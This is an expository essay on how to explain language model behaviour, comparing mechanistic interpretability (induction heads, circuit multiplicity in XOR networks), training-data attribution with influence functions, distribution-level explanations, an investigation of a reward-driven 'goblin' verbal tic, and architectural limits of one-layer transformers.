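The two-unit network from the screening-off argument shows the difference. It multiplies its input by 3 and then adds 1, so 5 becomes 15 and then 16. Suppose somebody proposes that the network first adds a third and then multiplies by 3. This gives the right output for every input, because 3(x + ⅓) = 3x + 1. Testing inputs and outputs alone therefore could not expose the mistake. But for an input of 5, the proposal predicts a middle value of 5⅓, where the network has 15. Also, if an engineer raises the middle value by 1, the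 network's output rises by 1, whereas the proposal predicts a rise of 3.

### How an induction head completes a name

Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a mechanistic explanation is the *induction head*, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Induction heads help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they make B more likely as the next token.

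Suppose a model has to continue the text "Ask Marta Veld for the recipe. Marta". The name is invented, so "Marta Veld" may never have appeared in the training data, but the model can still give "Veld" a high probability as the next word. Two attention heads are mainly responsible for this prediction.

The *earlier head* is in a lower layer. At every position, it attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the representation at the current position. The representation at "Veld" therefore encodes both that the current token is "Veld" and that the previous token was "Marta".

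The *later head* is in a higher layer, where it can use what the earlier head wrote. An attention head weighs each position by computing a list of numbers called a *query* at the current position and another called a *key* at every position so far. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. In an induction head, the weights make a token's query match the keys of positions that come *after* that same token. At the final "Marta", the best match is therefore "Veld" rather than the first "Marta", which comes after "Ask".

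The later head then copies the token it attends to by adding information about that token to the representation at the final position, in a form that raises the probability of "Veld" as the next token.

To illustrate the dependence with invented numbers, suppose the score is 5 at "Veld" and 0 at the other seven positions. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so "Veld" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 95%, of the attention. If the earlier head had written nothing, the key at "Veld" would no longer match, all eight scores would be 0, and "Veld" would get one eighth of the attention.

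Researchers can test each step separately. They can ablate the earlier head, for example by replacing its output with its average output over many other texts. If the account is right, the later head should no longer attend to its target, and "Veld" should become less likely. That result would be a little ambiguous, because other parts of the network may also use the earlier head's output. A more precise test removes that output only from the later head's keys.

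To test what the later head responds to, they can replace the information instead of deleting it. At the position of "Veld", they overwrite the information that the previous token was "Marta" with the information that it was "recipe". Attention should then move away from "Veld", although the customer's text hasn't changed. This test also helps to establish that the pattern is a representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property: the activations carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the activations misrepresent it. Here the intervention makes them misrepresent the previous token, so the network treats "Veld" as though it had followed "recipe".

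Testing the copying step requires another ablation. Researchers record the later head's shares of attention and hold them fixed, then neutralise only what the head carries over from "Veld". The head still attends to the right place, but the boost to "Veld" should vanish. If "Veld" stays just as likely, the head may not copy, or another head may be making up for the loss. Ablating the likely substitutes at the same time can help distinguish these possibilities.

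Some researchers would still call this explanation incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that recent work proposes an even narrower definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. Under that definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier token to predicting it. The definition would exclude most early work in the field, and few people have adopted it.

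### Training data and architecture against the four conditions

The same test can apply to explanations that cite training data or architecture instead of the mechanism. A training-data explanation might be that the assistant answers in cups because its pretraining text included many American recipes. An architectural explanation might be that it can complete "Marta" with "Veld" because its attention heads let it use earlier words.

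| Condition | Training-data explanation | Architecture-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Partly. It can explain the network's probabilities, but by something outside the network | Yes, if it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software |
| Ontic | Yes, if any real entity will do. No, if the entity must be in the model | Yes. Layers and attention heads are real parts of the model |
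| Causal-mechanistic | Causal, but with a gap between the training text and the output | Often causal, but with a gap where the learned weights do their work |
| Falsifiable | Yes. Retrain on metric recipes and see whether the cups disappear | Yes. Train a similar network without attention and see whether it can still complete the name |

The answer in the "ontic" row depends on how the requirement is worded. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires real, physical entities, and a collection of recipes presumably qualifies. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), requires real entities *within the model*, which rules out anything that exists only in the training text. This difference should matter little, since nobody doubts that the recipes exist.

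The gap is the more serious failure. A very large number of weight updates, and then a computation on the customer's request, come between the American websites and the word "cups". Somebody could try to fill the gap by tracing the training run step by step and then tracing the request through the finished network, but the second half of that account would be a mechanistic explanation. So a training-data explanation of an output can satisfy the condition only by including the mechanistic explanation it was meant to replace.

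An explanation based on architecture comes closer to a mechanistic one because it names entities and partly describes how they connect, but it omits the activities that particular parts acquired in training. Attention allows a head to find the token after the last "Marta" or to attend to every full stop, and the architecture doesn't determine which it does. Architecture may be enough when it rules a behaviour out. If no connection can carry information from one part of a text to another, we can explain why the first part has no effect on the second without examining the weights.

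### Is this just a matter of definition?

The table may seem to settle the dispute by definition. If "mechanistic" means "gives the steps between input and output", then a statement about recipes isn't mechanistic, and the table was unnecessary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who write about mechanisms have mostly described how scientists use the term rather than giving necessary and sufficient conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do set conditions, but they acknowledge that the model-level condition reflects the history of the field. One could imagine a causal-mechanistic science of whole AI systems. They don't use "mechanistic" as a value judgement, and they think other kinds of interpretability may well be useful in practice.

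Training counts as a mechanism by Machamer and colleagues' definition. It has entities (examples, weights) and activities (computing errors, adjusting weights) organised in a regular way, and it runs from random starting weights to a trained network. A detailed account of training would be a mechanistic explanation of how the assistant acquired its weights, but not of how it gets from "pancakes" to "cups", which is a different process with a different start and finish.

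So a broader definition of "mechanistic" would change which explanations the term covers without changing what anyone learns from them. If everybody agreed to call the explanation about the American websites "mechanistic", the customer who wanted to know how the assistant arrives at the word still wouldn't know, and an engineer who wanted to know which ablation would change it would still have to examine the network's internals.

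*Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* argues that certain models of how people recognise and categorise objects can meet the normative standards for explanations without being mechanistic. This goes against a conclusion one could easily draw from Craver's demanding standard, that an account without a mechanism is at best a summary or a sketch. If the paper is right, training-data explanations don't fail merely because they leave out the mechanism. They would have to meet other standards, such as whether they support interventions, and experiments like the retraining in the table could show which of them do.

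### Many circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic explanations also have trouble meeting their own standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the natural assumption that a network has a single mechanism for each thing it does, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 exactly when they differ. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1, check that they aren't both 1, and require both checks to succeed. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. These methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so one would expect evidence from inside the network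 to favour one of them.

The researchers followed two common strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they tested the possible sub-networks with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total.

It's easy to see how one neuron can support two readings. Say its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If everything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron computes "at least one". If the cut-off is 0.7, it computes "both". (These values are made up, but the search allowed for choices of this kind.)

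The algorithm-first search started with two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that might implement them. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm affected the output in the same way as making the corresponding change in the network. The search found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so the same small network qualified as an implementation of both.

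As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

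Méloux and colleagues stress that these are toy networks, and XOR has only four distinct cases (apart from a little noise), so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. The circuit counts also reflect a lenient test. A sub-network passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network relies on something else, and adding a harmless neuron to a circuit that passes may produce another that passes. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria that would also take account of the parts an explanation leaves out. Still, the trend with size in these experiments gives no reason to think the problem goes away in large language models, and anyone who thinks it does needs to argue for that.

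The problem has also come up in ordinary research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two groups who analysed the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model's mechanism.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which generalises well contains a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour. They argue that an explanation which predicts the activations at each layer and holds up under interventions is probably close to the ideal one, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. The XOR network is a problem for this argument because thousands of incompatible explanations of its behaviour pass the usual tests.

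They could reply that explanatory faithfulness requires more than passing those tests. The explanation must match the activations themselves at every layer, not just label some neurons as "on" or "off". That would eliminate many rival explanations. But a closer match takes a longer explanation, and in the limit it becomes the full trace of the computation, which they rightly consider a poor explanation. They accept that researchers must choose a level of precision to suit their purposes. Perhaps the most natural conclusion is that the network performs one computation, which people can summarise in many ways.

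### Limits of range and coverage

An explanation can also pass its tests because the tests were too narrow. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that are always equal, only the first of which affects the output. A simplified account in which the second input determines the output passes a formal test that compares interventions on the intermediate steps. It predicts every output correctly while the inputs are equal, but makes a wrong prediction when they differ. One commenter suggests that such an explanation should state its condition ("the inputs are equal"). The post's author replies that this would fix the predictions, but that the account would misdescribe the mechanism even where the condition holds.

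Researchers could misread the induction head in the same way. In "Ask Marta Veld for the recipe. Marta", the surname is the third token. If every test sentence had its surname in third place, the hypothesis that the later head always attends to the third token would fit the results as well as the correct one. Moving the name would distinguish the two hypotheses, but someone would have to think of doing it. This is a problem because people study mechanisms partly to predict what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

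These explanations also cover only parts of a model. The curve circuit belongs to the early layers of an image classifier, and induction heads are one component of a language model. Some explanations are also only approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a model's performance changes noticeably if researchers substitute certain published explanations for the part of the network they describe. Méloux and colleagues searched through every circuit, which isn't feasible in a large network. Some of what a large model computes may also be impossible to translate into concepts people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they present it as a conjecture without arguing for it.

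The model-level condition also limits what a mechanistic explanation can cover, because customers use a whole system rather than a single network. The supermarket's assistant might use one model to search a recipe database, a second to draft the answer and a third to check it for allergens. If the word "cups" came from the database, a perfect explanation of the network that wrote the answer would show only how that network copied the word.

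## Explanations from training data

Retraining the recipe assistant on metric recipes would test the counterfactual claim that a particular change to the training data or the reward would have changed the model's behaviour in a particular way. Every training-data explanation implies a claim of this kind, usually about a training run that never took place. The claim is specific enough to be wrong only if it states the change in training, the change in behaviour, and what stays the same.

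An explanation from training data can cite a single example, such as a page about pancakes; a feature of the whole distribution, such as the share of recipes that use cups; or a stage of training and what it rewarded, such as raters' preference for cups. A claim can be true at one level and false at another. The American recipes may together explain why the model uses cups even if no single page matters, and a new reward in post-training might stop it from using cups even if every recipe stayed in the pretraining text.

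### The influence of a single example

The obvious way to measure what one example did is to train the model again without it, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. With a billion examples, this would take a billion training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result without any retraining. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give a formula for the weights after the removal of an example z, which in slightly simplified notation is:

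θ(without z) ≈ θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

Here θ* is the trained weights, N is the number of examples and L(z, θ*) is the loss on z. The gradient ∇L is the slope of that loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average loss over all the examples. Where curvature is high, moving the weights raises the average loss sharply, so multiplying by H⁻¹, which divides by the curvature, makes the estimated shift smaller.

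A simple example is a model with a single weight θ that predicts θ for every input. Its training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on an example x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 4. The estimated effect of removing 10 depends on the slope of that example's loss at θ*, which is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature of the average loss, which is 1. The formula gives a new weight of 4 + ¼ · (−6) = 2.5. Retraining without 10 would give the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2, so the estimate is too high by 0.5.

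The error arises because the formula extends the initial rate of change in a straight line. If we reduce the weight of the 10 by ε, from ε = 0 (fully included) to ε = ¼ (removed), the best prediction is (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε). It starts to fall at a rate of 6, then falls faster because the total curvature of the loss shrinks as the example loses its weight.

| Removed example | Estimate | True value |
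|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each estimated shift is three quarters of the true one, so the formula ranks the examples correctly. For a model of this kind, the fraction is 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so with a million examples the estimate would be wrong by one part in a million.

People usually want to know how an example affected a particular answer, which calls for one more factor:

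change in loss on the query ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(query)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

An example has a high score if shifting the weights to do worse on it would also make the model do worse on the query. This step adds another straight-line approximation. Suppose the query is 3 and the model predicts 4, so its loss is ½. The formula estimates that removing the 10 lowers the loss by 1.5, to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. In fact, the prediction moves from 4 to 2, and the loss stays at ½.

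### What the estimates measure in a deep network

For a network with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, too many to invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this. GradSim ignores curvature and scores an example by how similar its gradient is to the query's. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. K-FAC approximates H with much smaller matrices for each layer. H may also have no inverse, since a network's loss can be flat in some directions. Researchers then add a small constant to the curvature, a step called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations of this kind to apply influence functions to language models.

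The estimated effect of removing a training example may not match the effect of retraining without it. Bae and colleagues trained five networks on images of handwritten digits, then retrained them after removing each of 20 random examples in turn. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks, so the estimates were close to useless for predicting the results of retraining from scratch.

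The researchers traced the mismatch to five sources. Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the finished ones, so a network with many good solutions can end up at a different one. Damping keeps the estimate close to the existing weights. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change from retraining comes from training for longer. The other two sources are approximation errors, one from the straight-line approximation and one from the rough calculation with H, and both were small.

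So Bae and colleagues think influence functions accurately answer a different question, which is roughly how the trained network would change if someone pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. They call the answer the *proximal Bregman response function*. In the same five networks, the estimates' correlation with it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

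The influence formula measures a property of the network's current weights. Given the same collection of recipes, it assigns the same scores to an assistant trained on them and to one whose identical weights arose by accident, although no recipe ever affected the second assistant. A high score shows that the weights are sensitive to an example. Concluding that the example caused this also requires knowing that it was in the training data, and preferably retraining without it.

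Randomness in training also makes an example's influence hard to measure. The same data produce a different model when the starting weights or the order of examples change, so comparing one run that includes the example with one that omits it mixes the effect of the example with the effect of chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose treating each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then how removing it changes that distribution.

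Measuring how removing a training example changes the variation in predictions between training runs, as well as their average, picks out examples that the average alone would miss. In one demonstration on a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

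Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the criticism that they match retraining poorly. They argue that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of training outcomes so little that the change takes many runs to detect. In their view, a method shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict random variation in a single run. They prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through an entire long training run. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90%.

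Both this diagnosis and the competing one from Bae and colleagues could be partly right. Bae's team retrained once per deleted example, so noise may explain some of the mismatch, but stopping training early would create a gap even without noise. Either way, the claim that "this page made the assistant say cups" is less certain than it sounds, because at best the page made assistants that say cups more likely.

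### Attribution in language models

Training examples whose individual effects are too small to detect can have a large effect as a group. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, provide perhaps the clearest recent evidence that influence scores identify training data that matter. They trained five small language models (about 67 million weights each) on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They then examined 15 points of grammar using pairs of sentences, only one of which is correct. For instance, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself".

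For each point of grammar, the team scored every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference and set aside those that directly contained the construction. They removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model from scratch with the same starting weights and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

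Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 grammatical constructions and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also specific to the construction, since removing a construction's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing sentences influential for a different one. The largest drops came mostly from constructions the models had never learned well, so 44 points shouldn't be taken as typical.

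It is less obvious *what* the influential sentences have in common with the behaviour. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random group did, but they met some of the structural conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. For the five constructions common enough to allow the comparison, removing 60,000 sentences that actually contained the construction did less harm. Someone who searched the training text for sentences that looked relevant would have missed much of what mattered. (Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it, is an extreme case.)

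Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland. When only the first model learned the property, they tested whether influence functions gave the removed sentences high scores. The models resembled GPT-2 and learned from up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the top-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and the size of the model.

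Facts seem especially hard to trace to training documents. Sindlinger and colleagues report earlier work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that support a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, TrackStar was worse at finding texts that state a fact than BM25, a standard search formula based on matching words.

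How damaging this is depends on what the method is used for. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes retrieval tests, in which a method should rank known supporting examples first, from tests based on retraining. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) uses a typical retraining test, which trains a model on each of 100 random subsets of the data and checks whether the method correctly ranks the subsets by their effect on an answer. A page about the Polish parliament may do as much to teach a model that Warsaw is the capital as a page that states it outright. If so, a method that ranks the parliament page higher fails the retrieval test but gets the counterfactual right. Retraining is the better test for the claim defined at the start of this section, but the word search is still better for a journalist who wants to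 know where the model got a fact.

Researchers can get more accurate estimates by differentiating through the whole training process to find how the finished model's loss on a query depends on the weight given to each training example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes this gradient as a near-perfect predictor of how changes to the training data affect that loss. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, especially for someone who wants to explain many answers, and the paper proposes ways to reduce this. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), which reports fine-tuning models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights and then retraining them without the most influential data, notes that each example contributes less as the dataset grows, and better estimates won't change that. Researchers can also use the same sort of calculation to trace a component inside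 the network, rather than an answer, to the training data, which they call mechanistic data attribution.

### The distribution as a whole

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explained some odd failures of language models without tracing any individual example. They asked what should be easy or hard for a system trained to predict the next word of internet text. Biologists reason similarly about birds. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year, so it should have a better spatial memory than related birds that rely less on stored seeds, and it does.

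Their main prediction was that a language model will do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoder moves every letter back by that number, whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In one case, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

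The argument behind the prediction uses Bayes' rule, by which

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second how common the answer is in general. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and its being common couldn't help it. But suppose the model's knowledge is imperfect, so that it gives a fit of 0.9 to the correct word "emit" and 0.1 to the wrong word "time", and suppose "time" is 20 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the wrong word wins. (These numbers are invented.)

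McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as one that shifts them by 2, and both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 were much better at it. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

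These models are long out of date, but this form of explanation is still instructive. GPT-4 had the same training data for both kinds of sentence, so the explanation depends on how much of that data each answer resembles, which is a great deal of internet text for one and very little for the other. The experiments support the prediction that McCoy and colleagues derived from the training objective. But because they varied the requests and not the training, they didn't show directly that GPT-4 would have done better on the unlikely sentences if its training text had contained more like them.

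They also deliberately make no claim about the mechanism. In a footnote, they say they are not claiming that a model computes the two factors in Bayes' rule. It may produce the same behaviour in another way. Their claims are also comparative, of the form "X is harder than Y", and a better prompt could raise accuracy on both.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a model with a different training history. OpenAI had optimised this model, an early reasoning model called o1, to work through a problem in steps before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Likelihood therefore still affected accuracy, although o1 did almost as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had on likely ones.

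Task frequency mattered less. At first, o1 seemed to do equally well on common and rare tasks, perhaps because both were too easy for it. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Even when its scores were nearly equal, o1 could need more reasoning for the rarer task. It formed acronyms from words' first letters with 100% accuracy and from their second letters with 99.9%, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. McCoy and colleagues conclude that this sort of explanation must account for every kind of optimisation a model has undergone. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning training, because o1 differs from GPT-4 in many ways, most of them secret.

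Experiments can be cleaner with smaller models because researchers can change the training distribution itself. English speakers say "she donated a painting to the museum" but tend to avoid "she donated the museum a painting". According to the theory of statistical preemption, people learn to avoid the unusual form by repeatedly hearing the usual one. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 with ten verbs. Fine-tuning on text that tripled the frequency of the usual form raised the paper's measure of preemption by 0.73. Tripling the unusual form lowered it by only 0.29, and a control condition barely changed it. A model that simply reproduced frequencies should have responded about equally in both directions, so the experiment supports a more specific claim than that models produce a form more often when they see it more often in training.

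The effect of a task's frequency in the training data also depends on the network. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes inserting new tasks into the pretraining data of OLMo models at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. A task's rarity can therefore be a good explanation for a small model's failure, but a prediction that a large model will fail for the same reason can be false.

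*Adam's Law* (2026) reports that language models answer a request better when it is worded in a more common way. The paper describes the step from a likely input to a correct output as a hypothesis, because that step depends on the model's internal mechanism, which the paper's framework doesn't capture.

### Rewards and the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", published in April 2026, concerns a reward used in training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

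Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its prompt asked the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

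The evidence so far is observational. The clustering doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt itself encourages whimsy, and people who choose it may ask about different things than other users do.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is stronger evidence because it compares answers to the same task, but it is still observational. Playful answers might score higher for other reasons and also happen to mention goblins more often. One could isolate the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again.

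The model was rewarded only when it had the Nerdy prompt, but it also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 30 to 90 mentions per thousand answers, the rate without it might rise from 1 to about 3. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

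In this step, OpenAI varied the prompt, which showed that the growth wasn't confined to the Nerdy condition. It did not vary the reward, so something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. Ruling that out would have required a second run without the Nerdy reward.

In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking became rarer. This suggests that the personality's prompt was a direct cause of many of these words, but it is little evidence about the role of training, because OpenAI had changed only the product. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still used more creature words than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

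OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop. A reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model writes more answers with the tic, and some of those become fine-tuning data, which strengthens the tic. The search of GPT-5.5's data also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data clearly contained material that could feed such a loop, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the recycled answers to see how much they contributed.

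Finally, OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward could test whether the models would have mentioned far fewer goblins without it, but OpenAI made both changes together, and its account includes no goblin counts for a model trained afterwards. The evidence for this claim is therefore mainly observational. The claim is probably true, since the clustering, the audit and the parallel growth all fit it, and a rival explanation would have to account for all three.

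Some readers objected that OpenAI's explanation covers why later models mentioned goblins more than earlier ones, but not why creature words arose at all, or why they were goblins rather than robots or dragons. Perhaps the pretraining text associated playful writing with goblins, or perhaps a few goblins in early answers happened to score well and the training loop made them more common. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone has to look inside the network, because both of these possible explanations are also about training.

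OpenAI carefully measured the transfer beyond the Nerdy prompt, but explained it only by noting that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays in the condition that earned the reward. This makes the transfer unsurprising but doesn't explain why the use of creature words grew nearly proportionally in the two conditions. The same internal components may promote creature words in both, with the prompt merely amplifying their effect. Researchers could look for such components and ablate them to see whether the model stops mentioning goblins both with and without the prompt. OpenAI's published account contains no such experiment.

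It would also help to know which rewarded answers taught the habit, but attribution is less developed for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls the reinforcement-learning stage a critical gap in the field. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion weights and tested whether attribution methods could find the training answers responsible. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. After Nautiyal controlled for the answers' fluency, the results for individual answers varied between seeds and even between sets of generated answers.

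## Explanations from architecture and training objective

The supermarket could replace every recipe in its assistant's training text without changing the network's design or the rule that scores its predictions, so some facts about the assistant may hold whatever text it learned from. People often use such facts to explain a model's failures. They say, for example, that it can't count letters because it reads tokens, or that it makes things up because it only predicts the next word.

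Some of these explanations describe a *limit*, meaning that no setting of the weights θ would make f(x; θ) behave in a certain way. A proof can establish a limit without anyone training a network. Other explanations describe a *tendency*, meaning that the weights training finds usually produce a certain behaviour. Establishing a tendency takes evidence from trained networks. In many bad arguments about language models, someone infers a limit from a tendency, or infers that the model has an ability because no limit rules it out.

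### Induction with one layer and with two

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses what small transformers can do with attention but no MLP blocks. With no attention layers, a model predicts from the current token alone, so it can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B together change the probability that C comes next. An induction head, which completes "Ask Marta Veld for the recipe. Marta" with "Veld", uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so it needs at least two attention layers.

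Skip-trigrams are fixed associations from the training text, so they are little help with an invented name. The network has to find whichever token came after the earlier "Marta", and in a single layer nothing marks that token. Compare two texts:

- Marta Veld met Piet Lund. Marta
- Marta Lund met Piet Veld. Marta

The two texts contain the same tokens in a different order. At the final "Marta", an attention head computes a weighted average over all the positions so far, and each term depends on the final token and one other token. Without information about position, the averages for the two texts are identical, so a one-layer network makes the same prediction for both, although the right answers differ. Information about position makes the averages differ, but still no single term shows that "Veld" is next to "Marta". The network would have to encode the order of the whole text in its averages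 and decode it afterwards.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can solve this task. Suppose the transformer has h attention heads, represents each position by m numbers, and stores each number with p bits of precision. If it solves the task for all sequences of n tokens over a three-symbol alphabet, then hmp = Ω(n), so the product of h, m and p must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only with the logarithm of n, if the alphabet has at most n symbols. Increasing n from a thousand to a million multiplies the one-layer minimum by about a thousand but only doubles the logarithm.

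The proof treats the network as a way to send a message. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. She doesn't know i, so her message must distinguish all 2ᵏ possible strings, which takes at least k bits.

Alice and Bob write a sequence together, in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol from Bob. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 3, they get 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The induction task is to name the symbol that followed the previous "?", which is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, the answer depends on sums over positions, and Alice can calculate her positions' share of each sum without Bob. She sends him the results, which take a constant times hmp bits, and he adds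 his own share to get the answer. If hmp were much smaller than k, she would have conveyed k arbitrary bits in a shorter message, which is impossible. The argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with the symbol Bob wrote before it, and then Alice can't calculate her share alone.

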